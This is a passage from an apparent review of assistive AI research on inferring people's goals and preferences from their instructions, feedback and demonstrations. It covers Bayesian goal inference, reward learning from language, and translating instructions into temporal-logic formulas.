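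Ying and colleagues showed films from 20 scenarios to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.97 when both had the instruction and at 0.93 when neither did. Before anyone moved, the instruction raised the model's average probability for the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64. By the end of the films, that probability was close to 1 with or without the instruction, so language mainly helped the model infer the goal earlier.

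An onlooker can learn from seeing the robot pick up the blue key because the modelled robot already knows the principal's plan, which a real assistant doesn't. Suppose the principal may want the green gem, which she can get alone, or the blue gem, which she needs help to get. A robot following her plan would wait on 90% of turns if she wanted green and on 20% if she wanted blue. The real robot waits for three turns because it can't tell which she wants. If it treats its own waiting as evidence, it compares $0.9^3 = 0.729$ with $0.2^3 = 0.008$ and concludes with 99% confidence that she wants the green gem. It then keeps waiting and becomes more confident each turn.

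The robot waited because it was uncertain, and it would have been just as uncertain if she had wanted the blue gem. Its waiting therefore carries no information about her goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the corrected posterior as

$$P\left(g \mid u_{1:T},\, a^h_{1:T},\, \mathbf{do}(a^r_{1:T})\right)$$

The *do-operator*, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, marks an action as imposed from outside the model, which cuts the action's link to its usual causes. To apply it, the assistant drops $P(a^r_t \mid \pi_g)$ from the product and keeps its probability at 0.5 after the three turns of waiting. Earlier models of cooperation had kept this term even when the observer was a member of the team. Ying and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that an assistant using their model should leave it out.

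The same error can affect any system that both predicts behaviour and produces it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. Suppose a machine that has no information about the prize's location uses this model to choose a box. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, it assigns probability 1 to having won, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

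In CLIPS, the effects of the robot's actions include how the principal responds. If the robot goes to fetch the blue key and she walks over to wait by the blue door, the robot can treat her walk as evidence about her goal. It also replans from the new situation, so its own actions still affect what it does next.

### Choosing help that suits several goals

Once the assistant has a posterior, it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

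$$a^r_t = \arg\min_{a^r}\sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{evidence})\,\hat{Q}_g(s_t, a^h_t, a^r)$$

Milli and colleagues' optimal robot acts on its posterior mean for the same reason. This matters most when the best action for the likeliest goal would be disastrous if the principal had a different goal. In one puzzle, the principal asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. Door 2 gives the quicker route to the blue gem, the goal to which CLIPS assigns the higher probability, but opening it leaves the green gem out of reach, whereas door 3 leads to both gems.

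Suppose the goal is the blue gem with probability 0.66 and the green gem with probability 0.34. Going through Door 2 has a cost of 10 if the goal is the blue gem and 100 if it is the green gem, which can't be reached that way. Going through Door 3 has a cost of 12 for either gem.

- Door 2: 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 100 = 40.6
- Door 3: 0.66 × 12 + 0.34 × 12 = 12

With these costs, Door 2 becomes the better choice only when the robot's probability that she wants the blue gem reaches about 98%. CLIPS also opens Door 3, and it can do so without identifying which gem she wants.

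Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared minimising expected cost with a rule that draws one goal at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. In the two-door puzzle, the random rule opened Door 2 66% of the time. Its plans were on average 9% longer across the gem puzzles and 22% longer in the household problems. The random rule did better in one puzzle, where the principal moved inefficiently and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. Minimising expected cost led the robot to confidently do the wrong thing there, while the random rule sometimes picked the right goal by chance.

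The calculation scores each action as if the goal will become clear immediately afterwards. It therefore assigns no value to actions that only provide information, such as asking a question.

### How CLIPS performed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 gem puzzles and 25 household problems. In the gem puzzles, the principal takes some steps and then gives one instruction, since a second would have made the goal too obvious. They also recruited 100 people, each of whom looked at 15 of the gem puzzles, ticked the gems that the principal might want, and chose how the robot should help. These are the averages for the gem puzzles:

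| | Probability on the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal, quickest key or door | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – |
| Literal, random key or door | – | 0.58 | 1.54 | – |
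| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

A random guess among four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so the actions-only version had learned little by the time of the instruction. No method could score 1, because some puzzles leave several gems equally plausible. CLIPS scored slightly higher than people at identifying the goal and clearly higher at choosing how to help. In the household problems, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for language only and 0.25 for actions only. The other methods' plans were 1.30 to 1.48 times as long.

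Some of these gaps depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. The assistant stopped learning once the principal had spoken, so that it had the same information as the human raters. When the researchers let it keep watching her, the share of correct help from the actions-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of CLIPS. An assistant that can watch for long enough loses much less by not understanding the instruction. In the gem puzzles, the literal assistants stopped once they had done what the principal asked, and she had to finish the job alone, while CLIPS went on helping. This is partly why the literal assistants' plans were longer, though they also chose the wrong key.

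The figure for GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images at the time, dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. The model had to reason from an image of the last frame of each film. When asked for "the red key", it answered that the principal wanted the red gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that it understood that a key opens doors of its own colour, but often misread the grid. It invented labels and missed which gems were behind which doors. They suggest that it might have done much better with a written description of the layout. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) returns to this kind of gridworld with later language models.

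### What the model of the principal leaves out

People judged the gem puzzles, but nobody worked with the robot. The researchers wrote the instructions, drawing on what people had said in exploratory studies, and a simulated principal carried out the rest of the plan. The simulated principal followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes, and gave up on the robot only when the robot seemed ten times more likely to be acting at random than helping. Real people follow plans less consistently, and Ying and colleagues noticed that their model's inferences could go wrong if the principal stood still for a few extra turns, because the model had to explain the pause by some goal.

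Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested a related design with people. A person and a robot arm build a structure from blocks, and each sees only a flat picture of it from their own side. The robot keeps probabilities over the pictures the person might have. It uses language models to predict what the person would do given each picture and to score how well the predictions match what the person did. This replaces the search-based planning in CLIPS. When the robot made this inference, the human–robot team needed fewer steps and people reported more trust in the robot. But only five people took part, all graduate students, so this is early evidence that the approach can work with real partners.

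CLIPS also has to evaluate every goal on its list and every command that each plan could produce. This works for four gems or a dozen household tasks, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't scale to many more. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this problem for inference from actions alone. As someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, the model proposes likely words from the letters it has seen, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the person's actions. With I, N and K in place and a P available, "pink" looks likely. If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes a poor explanation, because spelling it would now require removing the T.

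Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot infers a person's goal from both language and actions, without a fixed list of goals. A language model suggests dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, and adds or drops suggestions as the cooking goes on. In 967 simulated sessions, the robot averaged 4.9 mistakes without asking any questions, compared with 11 to 14 for the other methods tested. The same method averaged only 1.9 when given the complete list of 30 recipes, so the open-ended list still led to more mistakes. The language model also scores how well each dish fits, whereas CLIPS calculates a likelihood from a plan. Ghose and colleagues list the variability and opacity of the language model's scores among their method's limitations.

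The designers also wrote the list of salient actions by hand. No plan in the gem puzzle can produce "wait by the door", because waiting and walking aren't on the list. If a principal said it, the language model would still give the sentence some small probability under each command, and the assistant could favour a gem because of accidental differences between those probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning from data which actions people mention, or working out which ones are most distinctive of a plan.

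Even with a better list, the modelled principal mentions a random few of her planned actions, whereas the speaker in Jeon and colleagues' model compares what she could say and prefers the most useful option. Choosing at random lets CLIPS handle the principal who forgets to mention the second key, but it also discards evidence, because a careful speaker who needed two keys would usually have asked for two. CLIPS also lacks the kind of speaker Ying and colleagues describe, who considers which plans the listener might expect and mentions the steps that set hers apart. Its assistant learns nothing from silence, because the chance of speaking is the same under every plan. In the precursor, the principal spoke 95% of the time if her plan included salient actions and 5% if it didn't, so silence was evidence that she needed no help.

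Finally, CLIPS can interpret what the principal says only as a summary of a plan. It has no command for "red keys open red doors" or "I'd rather not carry anything heavy". The second remark is about what she finds costly, which the assistant can represent only through the four sets of costs its designers gave it.

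## Reward features learned from what people say

A remark such as "I'd rather not carry anything heavy" expresses a lasting preference, which a list of four gems can't represent. The simplest hypothesis space that can represent it is the one Milli and colleagues use for orders, with a weight for each feature of an outcome. For a flight, the features might be the airline, a low price and an early departure:

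$$r(\text{flight}) = \theta_{\text{airline}}\,\phi_{\text{airline}} + \theta_{\text{price}}\,\phi_{\text{price}} + \theta_{\text{early}}\,\phi_{\text{early}}$$

Each hypothesis is a complete list of weights. An assistant that has learned the weights can book flights the principal has never seen. The trouble is that she asks for a particular flight, and that flight comes with all its features at once. Suppose that on her first trip she says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and on her second she asks for the Delta flight:

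| | JetBlue flight | Delta flight | She asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | Cheap, early | Expensive, late | JetBlue |
| Second trip | Expensive, early | Cheap, late | Delta |

Suppose the assistant considers only three hypotheses: she cares only about flying JetBlue, only about a low price, or only about leaving early. Whichever feature she cares about is worth 1. On the first trip, the JetBlue flight is worth 1 and the Delta flight 0 under all three hypotheses, so each keeps its probability of one third. On the second trip, with $\beta = 2$, she would ask for the Delta flight 88% of the time if she cares about price, and 12% of the time under either of the other hypotheses. Her request for the Delta flight therefore raises the probability that she cares about price to 0.79 and lowers the other two to 0.11 each. If she had asked for JetBlue again, the airline and early-departure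 hypotheses would both have risen to 0.47, and the assistant would have needed a third trip to distinguish them.

Most people care about several features at once, so even two requests are consistent with many combinations of weights. If she never makes mistakes, the first request means that the three weights add up to at least zero, and the second means that $\theta_{\text{price}} \geq \theta_{\text{airline}} + \theta_{\text{early}}$. Someone who likes JetBlue a little and low prices a lot satisfies both conditions.

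### What the choice of words adds

So far the assistant has inferred her preferences only from which flight she asked for. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) also use how she described it. On the first trip, she could have picked out the same flight by saying "the cheap one" or "the early one". Her saying "JetBlue" instead is some evidence that the airline matters to her.

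Their modelled speaker wants to get the right flight now and also to reveal preferences that will help with later bookings:

$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

$M$ is the set of flights on offer. $P_{\text{action}}$ is the probability that she would use these words to pick out the flight she would want if $\theta$ were true. $P_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability that someone with these preferences would use these words to describe those preferences, regardless of the flights on offer. The number $\alpha$ sets how nearsighted she is, much as the horizon does in the mushroom game.

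In the first trip, let the three phrases pick out the JetBlue flight equally well, so that $P_{\text{action}}$ is one third under every hypothesis. Also suppose that someone describing her preferences says "JetBlue" 80% of the time if she cares about the airline and 10% of the time otherwise. The posteriors are then:

| What the assistant uses | Airline | Price | Early departure |
|---|---|---|---|
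| The flight only (α = 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The description only (α = 0) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired people online to play a booking game. The "user" received a secret list of eight weights and described the best of three flights. In later rounds, with new flights but the same weights, the "assistant" could guess or ask for another description. Both players gained points for a correct guess and lost points for a wrong one. The dataset, FlightPref, has 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some, such as "i like the flight that is $64", are useless for any other trip, while "anything but american" applies to every trip.

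Lin and colleagues then gave their model the utterances and had it choose among new sets of three flights. The flight-only version represents the older pipeline, which maps a sentence to an action and then infers a reward from that action alone. For comparison, they also scored hypothetical assistants given the exact values of some of the eight weights and no information about the rest.

| Assistant | Best flight chosen in new sets |
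|---|---|
| Knows one weight exactly | 43.0% |
| Flight only | 52.8% |
| Description only | 57.8% |
| Flight and description | 59.1% |
| Knows three weights exactly | 60.2% |

Guessing would score 33%. Most of the gain over the pipeline comes from the description, and the flight adds only 1.3 points. The flights matter more as a game goes on. People tend to name the features they feel most strongly about, which helps a great deal at first, but then they repeat themselves, while each new set of flights keeps giving information about all eight features.

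The test was somewhat easier than real bookings would be, because the players were acting out preferences they had been given and the researchers tested on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which people had understood each other best. There was still room to improve, since using the better of the two single-source versions in each round would have scored 62.9%. It is hard to know which version to trust, because someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may only be saying which cheap flight she means.

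### Learning from praise and criticism

The users in the booking game described what they wanted before the assistant acted. People who teach also react to what the learner has just done. In their experiment, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had one person steer a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes of unknown value. A second person, who could see the values, sent chat messages after each level. The messages from 104 pairs contained three kinds of feedback:

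| Kind | Example | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | The objects the learner just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects anywhere |

An imperative message here is an instruction that arrives too late to follow, but the learner can still use it as evidence about the reward. All three kinds fit one equation. The learner turns each message into a list $f$ of the features it concerns and a number $\zeta$ for how positive it sounds, then assumes that

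$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where $w$ holds the unknown weights. This is Bayesian linear regression, which finds the weights that best explain the tone of the messages while keeping track of how uncertain each weight is.

The message "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13 for tone and, with the paper's settings, moves the estimate for blue squares from 0 to 12.7. Praise is more ambiguous. If the learner has collected equal numbers of pink squares and yellow circles, a compliment that scores +17 raises both estimates to about 16, because the praise could be for either. If the teacher later says that yellow circles are worthless, the estimate for pink squares rises further, since the praise must have been for them.

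Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The *literal* one uses the equation as it stands. The *pragmatic* one adds two rules: a bare phrase such as "pink circles" counts as praise, and features that a message leaves out lose value. The third is a small neural network that learned from the recorded games to predict the weights directly from a message and the learner's last moves. Another 148 people then taught these learners live:

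| Learner | Average score (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners with less information, since only the humans were shown their running score. But it isn't a pragmatic listener in Goodman and Frank's sense, because it doesn't compare what the teacher said with what else the teacher could have said. The researchers wrote its two rules by hand and tuned them for this game. The second rule could easily mislead a booking agent, since a traveller who asks for a cheap flight hasn't said that she dislikes window seats.

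The learners gained little from instructions. When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one kind of message, it scored 58.2 with descriptive messages, 50.4 with evaluative ones and 31.7 with imperative ones. Teachers used imperatives in only 6% of levels, compared with 34% for descriptions and 63% for evaluations, probably because a whole route is hard to put into words. An assistant that learned only from commands would therefore miss most of what these teachers said. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

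### Finding out which features matter

In both games, the designers knew every feature that could matter. In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carrying coffee across a table starts instead with 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of a laptop, a person and the table. In this approach, called language-conditioned reward learning, a neural network computes the reward from these numbers and an instruction, and is trained on demonstrations paired with instructions. With few demonstrations, the network can easily learn coincidental patterns. If the laptop always happens to be beside the person, the network may learn to avoid the person rather than the laptop.

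*Masked IRL* uses a language model to prevent this. The language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). For "stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the hand and the laptop are relevant. Training then adds a penalty, the *masking loss*, whenever an irrelevant number affects the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\left|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid u) - r(s \mid u)\,\right|\right]$$

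Here $s$ is a state from the demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If shifting the person changes the reward from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. Shifting the laptop adds no penalty, because $m_j = 1$ removes that term. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the network's usual error in explaining the demonstrations.

The penalty lets strong evidence from the demonstrations still outweigh a mistake by the language model. A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network, but a wrong mask would then permanently remove information. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks and poorly with the language model's own masks, while the penalty worked with both. The researchers measured how often each learned reward gave the better of two trajectories a higher score. Their method beat ordinary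 language-conditioned learning by up to 15%, and the ordinary method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

The demonstrations also help with vague instructions. When the instruction is only "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". The right instruction was among its suggestions 76% of the time in an easy version of the problem, where the person cared about one object out of three. The researchers trained the reward networks on the rewrites from their most accurate run.

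The result is a single reward function with no probabilities attached, so the robot can't tell a doubtful mask from a certain one. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, build a similar mask into a Bayesian update. A driver nudges the steering wheel away from some traffic cones and says "stay away from the cones". The nudge also moves the car off the centre of its lane, and from steering alone the car can't tell which change she wanted. A language model marks the relevant features, suggests a change $\mu_i$ to each weight, and rates its own confidence. The new weight is

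$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the nudge changed feature $i$. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident. $\Lambda_i$ sets how firmly the car holds on to its old weight, and it is large for features the mask leaves out.

In an invented example, the nudge changes both features by 2. Without language, and with $\Lambda = 1$, both weights rise by 2. With language, the cone feature might have $\Lambda = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\mu = 3$, so its weight rises by 2.8. The lane feature might have $\Lambda = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\mu = 0$, so its weight rises by only 0.02.

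In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught the car more accurately this way than with steering alone or with the language part of the update alone. Their language was messier than the researchers' test phrases. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the car's features, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Abi Nader and colleagues do not model how a speaker chooses her words, which they considered infeasible for free speech. Instead, they treat the language model's suggestion as a noisy measurement of what she wants. The accuracy of the update therefore depends on the language model's confidence ratings, which they assume are reasonably accurate.

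### When the important feature is missing

A mask can only select from what the system already represents. Suppose a traveller always picks the flight that lands nearest her home, but the booking agent represents only price. On one trip that flight is the expensive one, and on the next it is the cheap one. Each request alone fits a taste for high prices or for low ones. With $\beta = 2$ and a weight of 1 or −1, the two requests together have a probability of 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11 under either taste, compared with 0.25 if she were choosing at random. The agent's best explanation is therefore that she chooses at random, although she followed the same rule both times.

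When a robot's reward model lacks a feature, sensible instructions look like mistakes, an effect that Milli and colleagues measured in simulation. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may need a lot of varied input to detect the missing feature, since each request makes sense on its own.

Once a robot notices that a feature is missing, a language model can suggest one. Peng, Li and colleagues (*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, 2024) show the model a person's demonstration and the robot's best attempt, and ask which feature explains the difference. The model names one, such as the distance to a laptop, and writes code to measure it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then sets the feature's weight, and the process repeats until the robot's behaviour matches the demonstration.

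On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, this method scored 0.90 on the laptop task when the robot had to reach new goals. Asking the language model for all the features in advance scored 0.53, and letting it choose the weights too scored 0.63. These scores were lower partly because the language model listed many features that didn't matter. But when the missing feature was the distance to a person, letting the language model choose everything did just as well. Peng and colleagues used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough, which no real robot could do.

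The principal can also name the missing feature herself. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the distance to the laptop as a feature, widens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The paper derives this from Bayes' rule, with sets of features as the hypotheses:

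$$P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi, u) \propto P(u \mid \Phi^*, \Phi)\,P(\Phi^* \mid \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ is the robot's current set of features and $\Phi^*$ is the person's. The robot takes the language model's answer as the most probable set and discards the rest, without ever computing these probabilities. In a test that required all three kinds of edit, the method scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated the full method better at understanding what they meant than either of the two methods they compared it with.

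So language can extend the hypothesis space, at least for features that a language model can guess and write code for. Common preferences, like keeping coffee away from electronics, are easy to guess, but the paper acknowledges that personal or counterintuitive ones are harder. If the user worries about her laptop because it holds her only copy of a manuscript, but doesn't care about the old phone beside it, the robot will avoid both. A system that kept some probability on the narrower feature could recover when she next reached for the phone, but this one needs another correction. The method also uses her words only to decide which features matter, so it learns nothing about the size of a weight from "stay *even further* away".

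A weighted sum of features can't represent some wishes, even when every relevant feature is present. These robot systems add up feature values over the states in a trajectory. If the features are time spent watering the plants and time spent vacuuming, both totals are the same whichever job comes first, so no choice of weights can represent "water the plants before you vacuum".

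## Temporal logic and programs as hypotheses about the objective

Repetition causes a similar problem to order. Suppose one feature counts how often the robot waters the plants. No weight on this feature makes watering exactly once the best choice, because every watering raises the reward if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Conditional commands can also be hard to represent. "If the alarm sounds, stop" is easy if the robot may move again once the alarm falls silent, because a negative weight on "moving while the alarm sounds" is enough. It is harder if the robot has to stay still even after the alarm ends. Moving through a quiet room is then forbidden after an alarm and fine otherwise, although the current state looks the same in both cases.

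These objectives depend on the past. A designer can handle them with an ordinary weight by adding a fact such as "the alarm has sounded" to the state, but would have to predict which facts every future instruction will depend on. Temporal logic lets the designer write such objectives directly. Standard algorithms then turn each formula into a small state machine that tracks the relevant facts.

### Always, eventually and until

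*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, builds formulas from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

- **G** p ("always"): p is true at every moment from now on.
- **F** p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- p **U** q ("until"): q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

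| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| "Kitchen before bedroom" | (¬bedroom **U** kitchen) ∧ **F** bedroom |
| "Water the plants", once | **F** water |
| "Water the plants", for ever | **G F** water |
| "Keep the plants watered" | **G** moist |
| "If the alarm sounds, stop", while it sounds | **G**(alarm → stopped) |
| "If the alarm sounds, stop", for good | **G**(alarm → **G** stopped) |

The first formula needs its second half because a robot that visits the kitchen but never the bedroom satisfies the first half. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) justifies using LTL by its ability to combine order, completion and avoidance in one formula.

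A formula is also a reward function, which gives 1 to every trajectory that satisfies it and 0 to the rest. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) treats formulas this way and computes a posterior over them.

"Water the plants" has two rows because someone could say it to a neighbour helping for an afternoon or to a robot that stays in the house. **G F** water means that at every moment there is another watering to come. It doesn't specify how often, so a robot could wait a year between waterings and still satisfy the formula. *Signal temporal logic* adds time limits. If time is in days, **G F**$_{[0,3]}$ water means that the next watering is never more than three days away.

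Watching someone water the plants may also fail to show whether the task is to water them once or to keep watering them for ever, because every recording ends. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) therefore defines demonstrations as finite sequences. Over an infinite sequence, **G F** water means that watering keeps recurring for ever, but over a finite one it is true whenever the last step is a watering, even if that is the only watering.

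Repetition can also take more data to learn. In one test in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), the true task was to reach *b* and to keep returning to *a*. With 40 or fewer examples, the learner found only "eventually *b*". With 50, it added the returns to *a*. In another test, the task was *a* and then *b*, but even with the larger samples the learner found only "eventually *a*, and eventually *b*", with no order.

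### Prior and likelihood for formulas

There are infinitely many formulas, so nobody can assign each one a prior probability by hand. The usual solution is a grammar that builds formulas at random, choosing an operator or a basic statement at each step. Longer formulas require more choices, each with a probability below 1, so they tend to have a lower prior.

In this invented example, each extra symbol in a formula halves its prior. The table shows what the assistant would conclude about three formulas from each of two sentences.

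| Formula | Prior | Likelihood of "water the plants" | Posterior | Likelihood of "keep the plants watered" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F** water | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **G F** water | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| **G**(dry → **F** water) | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The third formula means "whenever the soil is dry, water it at some point", which is probably closest to what a plant owner wants. It ranks below the second only because it is longer. A formula's length depends on which basic statements the designer chooses. If "moist" were a basic statement, **G** moist would have two symbols, the same as **F** water, and would therefore have the same prior.

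Bayesian inference of robot tasks as LTL formulas goes back to Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). Their evidence was demonstrations, with no instructions. To keep the search manageable, they considered only formulas with three parts:

$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{global}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{eventual}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{order}}$$

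The first part lists what must always hold, the second lists subtasks the robot must complete, and the third lists which subtasks must come before which others. Their prior includes each candidate clause in the first two parts with probability 0.8, so it doesn't favour short formulas. For the third part they tried three priors: one puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another allows several independent sequences, and the last allows branching trees.

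They had no model of how the demonstrator plans, so they based the likelihood on a counting argument. A formula with $N$ clauses allows $2^N$ combinations of true and false clauses, and they treated all of these as equally likely by chance. If a demonstration satisfies both formulas, then

$$\frac{P(\text{demonstration} \mid \varphi_1)}{P(\text{demonstration} \mid \varphi_2)} = \frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}}$$

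Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that fits the formula. A clause that holds in all ten of ten demonstrations therefore multiplies the likelihood by 1,024, because the model assumes that someone who didn't care about the clause would have satisfied it only half the time. A formula that a demonstration violates gets a very low likelihood, which they set so that one violation cancels out four demonstrations that fit. When they removed the doubling, the model favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task.

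In a simulated task with five places to visit, three of them in a fixed order, the model ranked the true formula in its top five once it had ten demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. Some arrangements stacked a bowl on a small plate on a dinner plate, so order mattered. The model found the true formula when it used the prior that allows independent sequences. With the branching prior, its most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, which had happened in all but four of the demonstrations.

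The assumption that people satisfy an irrelevant clause half the time is often badly wrong. Almost no one touches the ceiling while setting a table. If "never touch the ceiling" were a candidate clause, every demonstration would double its likelihood, even though none would be evidence that anyone cared about it.

### Translating sentences into formulas

An assistant that learns from words needs a link between sentences and formulas. In most recent work, a language model translates the sentence into a formula. This provides a grounding in Jeon and colleagues' sense, because the formula specifies which trajectories the sentence permits. A planner can then find behaviour that provably satisfies the formula. But *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that the proof applies only to the translated formula, so if the translation is wrong, the robot will provably do the wrong thing.

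*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps several translations of an instruction instead of choosing one. Its main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The robot may have to avoid A only on the way to C, or on the way to either place. A grammatical parser finds both readings and scores them, giving the narrow reading a probability of 0.68 and the broad one 0.32. On 12 test sentences, the method found every reading the researchers had identified by hand. It can't yet handle instructions that don't mention times.

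These probabilities reflect how the parser scores the grammar, and they would be the same whether A was a rug or an open stairwell. A Bayesian assistant can add what it knows about the principal. Suppose A is a stairwell, and the assistant starts out 90% sure that she wants the robot to avoid it on every route. If it treats the parser's scores as likelihoods, the products are 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.068 for the narrow reading and 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.288 for the broad one. Normalizing gives the broad reading a posterior of 0.81, so the robot should stay away from the stairs.

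Other systems request help when a translation is uncertain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds each formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries a language model ten times for the next symbol and counts how often each answer comes up. It then uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that relies on examples with known translations, to decide which answers are common enough to keep. If more than one remains, the system queries a second language model, and then the user if the two models still leave several options. With a target of 99% correct translations, it achieved 99.2% and needed the user's help with 4% of instructions. Without the second model, it needed help with 36.5%.

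A formula is "correct" here if it matches the reading the researchers chose. In one of their instructions, the robot must stay out of a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the robot's user interprets such sentences differently from whoever supplied the examples.

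*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the system withhold translations it rates as unreliable. In the paper's test, GPT-5.2, given 20 examples, mistranslated 48% of instructions. One check repeats the translation five times and looks for disagreement, but in signal temporal logic, 37.5% of the translations that came out the same every time were still wrong. The other check translates the formula back into English and compares it with the original sentence. Combining the two checks worked better than using either alone.

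Even so, when they limited wrong translations to 10% of all instructions, the system accepted only about 35% of the translations into signal temporal logic. Withheld translations don't count as wrong under this limit, so up to 29% of the accepted ones could be wrong. For ordinary LTL, the system withheld every translation.

Part of the difficulty comes from the benchmark, which gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions. A smaller model trained for this kind of translation made errors only about 2% of the time, so many of GPT-5.2's errors may reflect unfamiliar conventions rather than misunderstood English. Consistency and back-translation measure whether a formula matches the sentence, not whether the principal would want what the formula describes.

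### Programs that write the formula

An LTL formula refers to a fixed list of statements, so "Water plant 1 and water plant 2" covers a house with two plants, but a third plant requires a new formula. A program can inspect the house and generate the right formula for it.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use Python programs of this kind as hypotheses. Each program takes a description of the scene and returns a task in a small subset of temporal logic, which can express goals, sequences of goals and constraints to maintain along the way. In simplified form, their example of putting utensils upright into a pot in order of size looks like this:

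```
def objective(scene):
    utensils = sort_by_size(find_utensils(scene))
    steps = [achieve(inside(u, pot)) for u in utensils]
    return constrain(upright, sequence(steps))
```

The loop in the third line handles any number of utensils, and the variable `utensils` stores their order. Programs can also contain conditions, as in another of their tasks, which is to move the circles to the top right if there is a triangle and otherwise to move the boxes there.

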